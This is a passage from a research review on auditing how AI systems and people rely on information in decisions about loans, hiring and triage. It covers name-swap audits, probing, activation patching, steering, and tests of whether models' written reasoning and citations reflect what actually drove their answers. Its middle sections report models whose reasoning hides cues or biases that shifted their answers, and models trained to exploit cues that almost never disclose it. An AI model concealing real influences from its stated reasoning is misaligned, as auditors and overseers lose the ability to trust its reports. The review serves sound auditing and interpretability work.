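| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29 | 7.3 | 2.0 |

Some settings differed between the raw-number runs and the others, so the safest comparison is between the last two columns. All four models relied more on ordered levels, though for DeepSeek the difference could be due to chance. The models seem to treat a higher level as a sign of greater need. A lender could easily run the same test by replacing credit tiers or area deprivation scores with arbitrary codes.

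Results on real hospital records were mixed. Replacing a patient's insurer and admission source with values drawn from the other racial group's distribution moved Sonnet's choices by only 0.2 points. But when the researchers wrote a rule that gave weight to Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, switching a patient from private insurance to Medicaid moved Sonnet's choices by 40.3 points, whereas the rule supported a shift of 10.4 points.

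Accuracy would not have revealed these errors. In one condition with twelve fields, reliance differed by 16.7 points between models while accuracy differed by about two. The regression is a demanding standard because the rule's linear form and the noise level of the examples are built into it. "Warranted" here concerns only prediction, and Wu and Xiao leave open whether a use that the evidence supports would be fair or lawful.

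### Swapping names

A name is an easy proxy to edit. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 language models 24,024 pairs of job applications each. The two applications in a pair differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or white, and the model answered yes or no to a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, chose white names 2.12 percentage points more often. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear difference. (Two of the nine results would not survive a correction for testing 14 models.)

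The net gap understates how often the answer changed with the name. GPT-3.5-turbo gave different answers within 1,396 pairs, favouring the white name in 953 and the Black name in 443. An auditor would need placebo swaps between two names from the same group to find out how many of these differences would have occurred with any change of name.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction. In hiring, the pooled gap in shortlisting between Black and white names was −0.2 points, with an interval from −0.5 to 0.2. One of the five models, Qwen3.5-397B, had favoured Black names by 1.04 points in the study by Gao and colleagues. Both results can be right, because the applications and prompts differed and a pooled figure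 can hide one model's behaviour.

The format of a test can also prevent it from detecting anything. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four applications that were identical except for the name, the models returned a tie every time. They also returned a tie when only a hobby differed, so a tie is little evidence about race. When asked the purpose of such requests, the models usually identified a test of bias. The researchers therefore disguised the comparison by giving the four applicants different qualifications and balancing the names across many prompts. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places, which was at least comparable to any effect of the names.

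In these disguised rankings, additional data on hiring ruled out a penalty as large as the biggest one reported in an earlier study of charitable aid, but the data on lending and triage were too imprecise to do so. Vohra and Ravikiran also describe their own error in one subsample, where rewording the instructions seemed to reverse the racial gap. The Black and white names there had appeared on different applications. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect vanished.

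Other audits differ on which groups benefit. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews one in which Black women received the worst advice across 42 prompt templates, and another in which hiring and salary recommendations favoured white women's names. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) reports little or no average bias when the model has a clear job description. But Nemotron, one of the models tested, gave the same surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

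A name can also affect a decision before the deciding model sees anything, by changing the summary that model receives. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly a million résumé summaries written by four models. When the name changed, the facts in the summaries stayed largely stable, but the evaluative language varied, mostly in extreme cases. In a simulated hiring process, this variation made decisions less stable in both directions, which an audit of average gaps could miss. Deleting the name would not be enough, since the review in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites evidence that a résumé's prose can reveal demographic identity even after identifying details are removed.

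### Whether race or sex can be switched

Most of these methods depend on asking what would have happened if someone's race or sex had been different. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann objected to this question in a 2018 article on racial discrimination, and she and Lily Hu extended the objection in their 2020 paper "What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?". A causal graph treats sex as a trait of a person, and lower pay or a certain kind of job as its effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what it is to have that sex in a given society. If so, sex is not a separate trait that can be switched while everything else stays fixed, just as someone cannot lose all her tenants and property and otherwise remain the same landlord.

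One reply is to test the perceived signal. *Counterfactual Fairness* treats randomised names as an intervention on one aspect of race, "race perception". The auditor then claims only that changing the name changed the decision, which can be true whatever race is. This claim is narrow, since a model that ignores names may still respond to dialect or postcode. Vohra and Ravikiran also note that names carry connotations of social class that their design can't separate from race.

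Alvarez and Ruggieri reply that an auditor should change whatever would change along with gender, as their method does when it gives the counterfactual man a higher salary. This addresses the complaint that auditors hold too much fixed, but not Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main point. If lower pay is part of what it is to be a woman in that society, it is wrong to draw a causal arrow from gender to salary, because the arrow represents pay as an effect of gender rather than a part of it.

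Another reply is to state which causal paths are allowed. Estimating the effect along each path still requires the disputed graph, but the auditor may not need those estimates. If the lender's rules permit income and forbid postcodes, the auditor can rerun the applicant's file with a different postcode, without assuming anything about who she would have been. This can establish that the refusal relied on her postcode. Whether the lender therefore refused her because of her race depends on why people of different races live in different places and on what the lender was entitled to ignore.

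## Information encoded in a model and information it uses

The tests described so far change the model's input. An auditor who has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can also examine and change what it computes between receiving the file and producing its verdict.

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand long. A few dozen layers update these lists in turn, drawing on the lists for earlier tokens. After the last layer, the list for the final token determines how likely each next word is, including "refuse". The medical note can therefore affect the verdict only by changing activations, but it may also change many that don't affect the verdict.

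### What a probe can establish

A probe is a small classifier that an auditor trains to detect a piece of information from a model's activations. The auditor might run the screener on 2,000 loan files, half of them with a note about medical leave, and save the final token's activations from one layer. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and predicts that the file contains the note if the total is above a threshold. If the probe is right on 95% of files that it wasn't trained on, the activations probably carry information about the note.

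A flexible enough probe can also succeed by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, checked for this by adding a control task to their main task, which was to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. In the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so the probe had to memorise the labels. Selectivity is the accuracy on the main task minus the accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the main task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its nearly identical accuracy on the main task is much weaker evidence about the activations.

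For the loan files, the auditor could assign each employer a random "yes" or "no" and test how well the probe learns those labels. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still recommends this kind of check. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task, since the activations may make random labels easier to learn.

Even a highly selective probe shows only that a model encodes a piece of information. *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) finds that the university an applicant attended is a strong signal of race in a model's activations. This alone doesn't show that race affected any loan. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026), which recovers demographic information from résumés written by language models, warns that such information is a precondition for bias and not direct evidence of discriminatory hiring.

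### Erasing an item from the activations

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) test whether a model uses the information it encodes. They erase the information and measure the change in the model's output. To erase it, they train a linear probe for a property, remove from the activations the directions that the probe used, and train another probe on what remains. They repeat this until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common answer. As a control, they remove the same number of random directions.

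They tested this on BERT, an early language model, which had to predict words from its last layer of activations.

| Property erased | Probe accuracy (best guess) | Word accuracy before | After erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% (11.4%) | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% (13.2%) | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
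| Names of people, places, etc. | 93.5% (86.1%) | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could easily tell where phrases started and ended, yet erasing this information did not harm the model's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure (about 0.09). Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, so the two phrase results are better evidence that a model can encode information without using it. They apply to only one point in the model, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer.

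The row for grammatical relations shows why the random control matters. Erasing these relations meant removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions did nearly as much damage.

The directions a probe finds may also be the wrong ones to edit. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) argues that probes trained without a penalty on large weights tend to find directions that predict a property well but fail when researchers use them to change the output.

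### Copying activations from another run

Activation patching replaces activations instead of erasing them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual form. A researcher saves activations from a run on one input, writes them over the corresponding activations in a run on another input, and observes the effect on the output. In the loan case, the auditor would run the model on the file with a neutral note, save some of the activations, and insert them while the model processes the file with the medical note. If the refusal rate falls from 74% to 52%, the note's whole effect probably passes through those activations.

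A toy model with two activations shows how erasure and patching differ.

1. **Inputs.** With the medical note, the activations are h = (2, 1). A probe has found that the direction u = (0.6, 0.8) indicates medical leave. The file's score along it is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. With a neutral note, the same file scores 1.4.
2. **Operation.** Erasure sets the score to 0 by subtracting 2.0u, which gives (0.8, −0.6). Patching sets it to 1.4 by subtracting 0.6u, which gives (1.64, 0.52).
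3. **Output.** Suppose the log-odds of refusal equal the first activation. The original refusal rate is 88%. It falls to 69% after erasure and 84% after patching.

Erasure makes the effect look more than four times as large, because a score of 0 is far below the score of the file with a neutral note. If the log-odds were instead 0.8 times the first activation minus 0.6 times the second, they would equal 1 in all three cases and the refusal rate would stay at 73%. A probe would detect the medical leave equally well in both versions of the model, although only the original version uses it.

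### Internal tests of decisions about people

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, applied an intervention of this kind to hiring. They changed the names on 111 real IT résumés to signal race and gender, then asked language models whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. Racial gaps in interview rates were small with simple prompts, but grew when the prompts included details about a real employer or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The largest gaps reached 12 percentage points and favoured Black and female candidates. Most of the newer models in the later audit by Gao and colleagues also favoured Black names, but by much less.

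Karvonen and Marks then found a race direction and a gender direction in four open models by comparing average activations between groups in a separate, synthetic dataset. During hiring decisions, they moved each activation's score along these directions to the midpoint between the two groups, at every layer and token. The gaps typically fell below 1 point and always fell below 2.5. Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

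In one experiment, Karvonen and Marks signalled race with college affiliations instead of names. The models favoured candidates affiliated with Howard or Morehouse, both historically Black, over those affiliated with Georgetown or Emory. An input edit can't show whether the models were responding to race, prestige or something else about the colleges. But the edit to the race direction, which they had derived from other data, also greatly reduced this gap. This is good evidence that much of the effect passed through the models' representations of race.

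Evidence on whether such directions transfer between tasks is mixed. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) searched for a part of the activations that they could swap between two university applicants to get the same decision as swapping the applicants' names. The two swaps led to the same decision 74–85% of the time. Averaging this part across races reduced the racial bias of Gemma 2B, a small model, by 37–57%. But this part took up 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, so it may well contain more than race, and the method could fail when they changed the prompt's format. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) reports more success. Edits learned on one dataset significantly reduced racial bias on another in seven of eight cases, though the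 edits that reduced bias most also lowered accuracy the most.

In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) test for bias by editing a model's internal activations. They removed gender from 1,000 credit applications and then moved the activations along a masculine–feminine direction, a technique called steering. For Llama 3.1 8B, steering towards the feminine end lowered the predicted rate of bad credit by about 5 points, while stating the applicant's gender in the text changed it by only 0.7 points. First names used for only one gender produced a gap of 4.3 points, close to the steering result, but names used at least 90% of the time for one gender produced a gap of only 1.3. Steering had therefore pointed to an effect that stating the applicant's gender did not show, though names used for only one gender may differ from others in other ways, such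 as how common they are.

The results on simulated criminal trials are harder to interpret. Steering Saul-7B, a legal model, towards the Black end of a race direction raised convictions by 19.7 points when the direction came from dialect data and by 4.6 points when it came from another dataset. Stating that the defendant was Black lowered convictions by 14.7 points. An auditor who reported a single figure for the model's reliance on race would need to state which intervention produced it.

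In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), Tripathy and Buckmann tested 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or white. Gemma 3 12B approved 27.1% of the applications with Black names and 27.3% of those with white names. The researchers then calculated the average difference in activations between the paired applications and added multiples of it to the model's activations for 32 approved applications with white names. At 40 times the average difference, steering in some middle layers turned nearly all the approvals into refusals. Steering in the opposite direction had little effect on refused applications with Black names. The asymmetry was reversed in Qwen2.5, and steering didn't reliably change decisions in Llama 3.1.

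Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the hidden racial information is relevant to decisions. But the name swaps had produced almost no gap in approvals, so the steering result doesn't show that the original decisions relied on race. The average difference was about 1% of the size of the activations, so the strongest edit added a change of roughly 40% of their size. Placebo edits, which used differences between names from the same racial group, changed far fewer decisions, but those differences were also much smaller, which may explain part of the contrast.

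The result is better read as a sign that Gemma might treat the groups differently under other conditions. A second model searched for instructions that would make it do so. One prompt it found did not mention race but told Gemma to judge applicants' "social credibility", including by their names. With that prompt, Gemma approved 37.6% of applications with white names and 10.0% of those with Black names. A lender that has passed a name-swapping audit should therefore repeat it after changing the model's instructions.

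### How internal tests can mislead

Erasing one piece of information can damage others, because models often encode related information in overlapping directions. *MANCE* (2026) gives the example of gender and profession. If the auditor erases information about medical leave and the refusal rate falls, the edit may also have removed information about income. Such edits can also increase bias. In one test in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025), switching off some internal features reduced gender and race bias by about a tenth each but increased education bias by 75.5%. *Fair on the Surface?* (2026) reports that removing the gender direction from systems that recommend books and films made the recommendations for men and women differ more.

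Erasure can also be incomplete. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that when existing methods target information that a linear probe would miss, it can be unclear whether they remove it or only make it harder to recover.

A finding of no effect is also unreliable, because other parts of the model may compensate for the edit. If two sets of activations each carry enough information about the note, the output is overdetermined, and erasing one set changes nothing. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) therefore proposes checking patching results for redundant components. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025), patching a single layer changed patients' race in generated case descriptions less than it changed their gender. Patching several neighbouring layers together had a stronger effect on race, which suggests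 that the model spreads information about race more widely.

The edited activations may also be unlike any the model would produce from a real file. Karvonen and Marks chose the midpoint between groups partly because setting the directions to zero left Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. Patching reduces this risk because the inserted activations come from a real run, but they may still combine unnaturally with the rest of the file. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different ways of altering the input and measuring the result can lead to different conclusions.

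All these tests require access to the model's weights or activations, which a lender that rents its model usually can't provide. Karvonen and Marks measured hiring gaps in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but applied their internal edit only to open models.

### When an internal test adds to a replay

A replay directly measures causal reliance on a separate piece of text, such as the medical note. If removing the note lowers the refusal rate but erasing a "medical leave" direction doesn't, the decision still relied on the note. The auditor may have erased the wrong direction, or the note may have affected the decision through something else, such as its length.

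An internal test is more useful when nobody can edit the item without changing anything else, as with a dialect or writing style that runs through the whole application. It can also help explain an effect that a replay has already found. Suppose a note about an illness raises refusals, and the auditor wants to know whether the model responded to the illness or to a likely loss of income. The auditor could test the second explanation by patching only the activations that represent income, using values from the file with the neutral note. The auditor should first check that the patch changes the model's answers to questions about income but not its answers about health.

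Patching might also help when a single call to the model included both the note and a missed payment, and either would have been enough for a refusal. The execution trace can't settle such a case. The auditor could patch activations at successive layers and look for a point where information about the payment still affects the verdict but information about the note no longer does. However, compensation is especially likely in such a case, so finding no effect of the note would be weak evidence that the model hadn't used it.

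## The reasons a model gives for its decision

Patching needs the model's weights and a replay needs a restored system, but anyone can read an explanation. The screener may write out its reasoning before the verdict (a chain of thought) or give reasons afterwards. Either way, its reasons are declared links, like the citations in a log. For the medical note there are four possibilities:

| | The refusal relied on the note | The refusal did not rely on the note |
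|---|---|---|
| **The reasoning cites the note** | It counts the leave against her, and the refusal rate falls when the auditor replaces the note | It counts the leave against her, but the refusal rate stays the same without the note |
| **The reasoning does not cite the note** | It cites only her payment history, but the refusal rate falls when the auditor replaces the note | It cites only her payment history, and the refusal rate stays the same without the note |

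An auditor can see from the reasoning whether the model mentioned the note, but not whether the refusal depended on it. A mention can still show access. If the reasoning gives a date that appears only in the note, the model must have received the note or something derived from it. A mention is also a good reason to run a replay.

Auditors need a rule for what counts as a mention. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) counts an item as mentioned if the reasoning uses it as a justification or dismisses it as "not a factor", but not if the reasoning only repeats it from the file. Auditors should probably record dismissals separately. If the model writes that medical leave is irrelevant and a replay shows a 22-point effect, the reasoning is false as well as incomplete.

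### Planting a cue

To measure how often a model's reasoning leaves out a real influence, researchers usually introduce one themselves. Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in 2023. They gave models prompts with added features that favoured a particular answer, for example by attributing it to an authority figure. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), these features significantly shifted the models' answers, but the reasoning never mentioned them.

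Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a later version of the test on 12 reasoning models, which developers train to reason at length before answering:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a cue that points to a wrong answer, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switched to the answer that the cue favoured.
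4. Have another model judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the cue.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had used the same design in 2025. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Among the 10,276 changed answers in Young's own study, the rate was 69.7% overall, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size predicted these rates poorly, but they varied with the type of cue. Models acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor 53.9%, and a claim that they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation 35.5%.

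These rates depend heavily on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's version, almost twice its 2025 figure. Young suggests the score rose because the cues were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgement. A second classification method, which searched for keywords before asking a panel of models, gave 97.3% for the professor cue instead of 53.9%. Much of that gap may arise because a model can name the professor without admitting that it followed him. Young also compared single runs with and without the cue, so a few answers may have changed by chance. In those cases, reasoning that omitted the cue would have been accurate.

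A lender that stores only final answers would lose most mentions of the cue. In a rough keyword count, the cue appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes the gap as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement, though a short answer would leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

An auditor can use such rates to estimate how strongly a model's failure to cite an item suggests that it did not rely on that item. Suppose the auditor initially thinks it equally likely that the refusal did or did not rely on the note, and that the model cites 5% of the items it did not rely on. If the model cites 25% of the items it did rely on, its not citing the note lowers the probability of reliance only from 50% to 44%. If it cites 90% of them, the probability falls to about 10%. But the measured rates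 come from exam questions with planted cues, and a model could be much less likely to cite an applicant's health when it relies on it.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) finds that reasoning models mention cues significantly more often than other models. The 2023 results therefore probably understate how much current reasoning text reveals.

### Biases that the reasoning leaves out

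Arcuschin and colleagues studied loan, hiring and university admission decisions by seven models, looking for influences that nobody had planted. A language model reads some of the applications and proposes features that might matter. Software then produces pairs of applications that differ in one feature. The researchers report a feature as an unmentioned bias if it significantly shifts decisions and the reasoning cites it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped. They use "bias" for any systematic shift, whether or not it is unfair.

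Across 2,500 applications in the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of responses where the decision flipped. Five models favoured women by 1.5 to 2.8 points without citing gender as a reason. Three favoured applicants with better English by 2.1 to 4.8 points.

One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about religion. Claude treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in one version and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. A factor the model doesn't mention can therefore affect its decision by changing how it weighs a legitimate reason. Here, the model may have refused because of the debt ratio, but judged the ratio more harshly because of the unmentioned sentence about religion.

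The researchers checked their method by instructing a model to apply a bias, either secretly or openly. The method found 85% of the secret biases and correctly excluded all the open ones. But they collected only one response to each version of an application, so some of the loan decisions probably flipped by chance. In those cases the reasoning was right not to cite religion, so the 12.4% may make Claude look less candid than it was. The method also can't find a bias that nobody proposes, and it misses mentions that refer to the item through a proxy.

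### Changing the reasoning text

Reasoning that mentions every relevant item may still have no effect on the verdict. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this by interfering with the reasoning of a language model in four ways:

- **Truncation.** Cut the text off after each sentence and ask for the answer. If the answer is already settled, the remaining sentences did not produce it.
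- **Mistakes.** Falsify one sentence, let the model continue from there, and see whether the answer changes.
- **Paraphrase.** Reword the beginning and let the model continue, in case the exact wording carries hidden information.
- **Filler.** Replace the text with dots, in case the model benefits only from the extra computation.

One problem said that 30% of people own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, so the answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The edit changed its answer even though the question still said 24%. Across the eight tasks, paraphrasing made little difference to accuracy and dots did not improve it, so the benefit of reasoning seems to come from its content.

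How much the text mattered varied widely by task. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of fairly easy science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. The model got 96% of the easiest science questions right with or without reasoning, while reasoning raised its accuracy in algebra from 28% to 43%. This supports a common reply to the cue tests, that reasoning text is more informative when the model can't do the task without it. A logic test didn't fit this pattern, because reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet the answers depended on the text more than in any task except algebra.

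Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models depended less on their reasoning in most tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) examines whether this holds outside the one family of models they tested. More recent work, such as *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), corrupts individual steps to find where the reasoning most influences the answer.

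Developers' reports from 2025 differ in emphasis. As Young summarises them, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI argued that reasoning text can remain highly informative for monitoring even if it doesn't mirror the model's computation. The Anthropic study found that when training led models to exploit cues more often, their written reasoning disclosed this less than 2% of the time. Both can be true because a model may need to write out a long plan but not its reaction to a single cue. In the loan case, the screener may need written steps to calculate a debt ratio, but it can probably react to the words "medical leave" without any. Its reasoning is therefore likely a better guide to the arithmetic than to how the note affected the decision.

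*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. That may be true on some definitions of "faithful", but the auditor still has to find out what the note did. One way is to replace the note in the file, keep the original reasoning word for word, and rerun only the verdict. Any change in the refusal rate is then a direct effect that bypassed the reasoning. If the rate changes only in a full replay, where the model also regenerates its reasoning, the note probably acted by shaping the reasoning, even if the text never mentions it.

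### Comparing stated with measured influence

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) scores a model's explanations by comparing two numbers for each concept in a question, such as an applicant's age or gender. The first is the concept's measured effect, which is how much the model's answers shift when only that concept is changed. The second is how often the explanations present the concept as an influence, counted over the original and edited questions. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two numbers across concepts, which is 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly.

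They measure the shift by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a refusal rate of p on the original file and q on the edited one, it is

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − p)].

Here is an invented example for the loan file, which the screener refuses 74% of the time:

| Item changed | Refusal rate after the change | Measured effect | Explanations citing the item |
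|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30% | 0.42 | 95% |
| Medical note | 52% | 0.11 | 2% |
| Income | 70% | 0.004 | 90% |

The correlation between the last two columns is only 0.32, mostly because the explanations constantly cite income, which has little effect on the decision. If they cited income only 5% of the time, the correlation would rise to 0.96, even though they would still almost never mention the medical note. An auditor who cares about the note should therefore check its row and not rely on the overall correlation.

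In one question that Matton and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a rich man and a low-income man are helping at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements while the rich man checks the oven, and the model is asked which of them is generally incompetent. GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had an effect of 0.03 on its answers, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. The model almost always answered that this was undetermined and gave the ambiguity of the question as the reason. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, it frequently chose the man asking for help. The hidden influence seems to have been caution about stereotypes rather than prejudice.

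GPT-4o scored −0.34 on this question. A plain correlation of its three pairs of numbers would be −0.5, but three concepts are too few for a reliable estimate, so the researchers use a statistical model that pools information across questions. The 90% interval still runs from −0.92 to 0.28. Each of their two datasets had only 30 questions, and a language model wrote the edits. They acknowledge that the method can fail when concepts are correlated, for example when one item in a loan file is a proxy for another.

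### Citations added after the answer

Many systems retrieve documents and cite them in their answers. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also causally influenced the statement. A model that already knows the capital of Germany could answer "Berlin" from memory and then look for a document that agrees. The answer and citation would look the same as if the model had used the document.

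To test for this, they took short phrases from the cited answers of Command R+, a model built for such systems, added each phrase to another document, and ran the question again. When the model repeated the original phrase, it cited the altered document in 12% of cases if that document was random, and in 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) repeats the 57% as an upper figure for current systems in general, but that figure comes from one model in one artificial condition. The experiment also didn't test whether the answers depended on the documents, so it is better evidence that the model cites documents for superficial reasons than that it answers from memory.

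*The Deterministic Horizon* also proposes a direct measure for a claim c and a document d:

P(c | d present) − P(c | d removed).

Suppose the screener's explanation cites the policy manual for the statement that the lender caps debt at 40% of income. If this statement appears in 98% of runs with the manual and 97% without it, the score is 0.01. The citation is correct, but the statement hardly depended on the manual being there. As with any deletion, even a score of zero wouldn't prove that the model didn't use the manual.

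van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, used activation patching to examine how Llama 3.1 8B decides whether to cite. For the question about the capital of Uganda, the model seems to mark "Uganda" as a name that also appears in the document. Patching the activations at that word in the question could restore or break the citation, although the question itself was identical in both runs. The activations for the answer were not among the most decisive influences. This suggests that citing can run separately from answering, at least in one small model and on single-fact questions.

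Citations of legal authority raise the same problem. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, instructed seven models to name the authority behind each verdict, and the models named the right one in 66.7% to 100% of cases. In one task, each model chose the correct holding for an excerpt from a US court decision. Replacing the name of the precedent with "Doe v. Roe" changed the choice in at most 21.7% of cases. The rest of the excerpt may have been enough to identify the holding, so the name could have been redundant rather than ignored.

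In another task, the models had to judge whether a contract contained a given obligation. The researchers swapped the obligation for a different one, which changed the correct answer in 12 cases per model. The models changed their verdicts in only 50% to 66.7% of those cases. But their accuracy on the whole task was between 57.7% and 76.7%, so some unchanged verdicts may be ordinary errors. An auditor of the loan refusal could run a similar test by replacing the rule the screener cited with one that permits the loan. The auditor should first check that the screener applies both rules correctly in simple cases.

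## Measuring whether people relied on a system's output

When the screener only advises, an auditor also has to find out whether the loan officer relied on its recommendation. Counting how often the two agree is not enough, because they can agree often by chance. If each independently refuses 70% of applications, both refuse 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of files and both approve 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they agree 58% of the time even if the officer never sees a recommendation. Real officers and systems will usually agree more often than that, because they use the same payment histories.

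Low agreement doesn't rule out reliance either. An officer who dislikes the screener might approve some applicants because it recommended refusal. Those decisions causally rely on the recommendation, even though she agrees with it less often than she would if she ignored it.

Researchers measure behavioural reliance by what people do with a system's output, such as moving their answer towards it, and subjective reliance by what people report through trust scales, stated intentions or accounts of their reasons. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments with behavioural measures and found little consensus on which ones to use. None of these measures shows whether the person using the output had the authority, time and skill to disagree with it, or whether the law would count their involvement as meaningful.

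### Comparing answers before and after the advice

In most of the experiments in the review, people give their own answer, see the advice and can then revise their answer. In a hypothetical test of this kind, the auditor gives the officer 200 past loans whose outcomes the lender knows, so the right answer is to refuse the borrowers who defaulted and approve the rest. The officer answers, sees the screener's recommendation and answers again.

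| Her first answer | Recommendation | Files | Final answers that match the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 110 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 28 |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | 18 |

The agreement fraction is the share of a person's final answers that match the system's recommendation. In this example it is 176 of 200, or 88%, but she had already reached 130 of those 176 answers alone. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which she changes to the recommended answer, here 46 of 70, or 66%.

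For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice. Suppose she first estimates that an applicant can afford £100 a month, the screener suggests £160 and she settles on £130. The weight of advice is

(final − first)/(advice − first) = (130 − 100)/(160 − 100) = 0.5.

A weight of 0 means that the officer ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it. (The appendix to the review by Raees and Papangelis inverts the fraction that defines the weight, which would turn 0.5 into 2.) The measure is undefined when the advice equals her first estimate, so it misses advice that only makes her more confident. An average of 0.5 can come from an officer who always moves halfway to the advice or from one who adopts half the suggestions and ignores the rest.

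The switch fraction counts switches to correct and incorrect advice alike. Relative AI reliance is how often she switches to the advice when it is correct and her first answer was wrong, here in 28 of 40 cases, or 70%. Relative self-reliance is how often she keeps her first answer when it was correct and the advice is wrong, here in 12 of 30 cases, or 40%. Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced both measures in 2023 to assess appropriate reliance, which they define as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly.

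An older approach, which 10 of the 22 experiments use, counts how often people follow incorrect advice. By that count she over-relied in 38 of 50 files, although in 20 of those she had made the same mistake before seeing the recommendation.

The choice of definition can decide the verdict. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, list three ways to call acceptance of advice excessive:

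1. People accept advice more often than it is correct. She accepts 88% of recommendations and 75% are correct, so her reliance is excessive.
2. People accept incorrect advice more often than correct advice. She accepts 76% of the incorrect recommendations and 92% of the correct ones, so it isn't.
3. People accept incorrect advice when they would have been right alone more often than they accept correct advice when they would have been wrong. Her rates are 60% and 70%, so again it isn't.

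### Relying too much and relying on the wrong files

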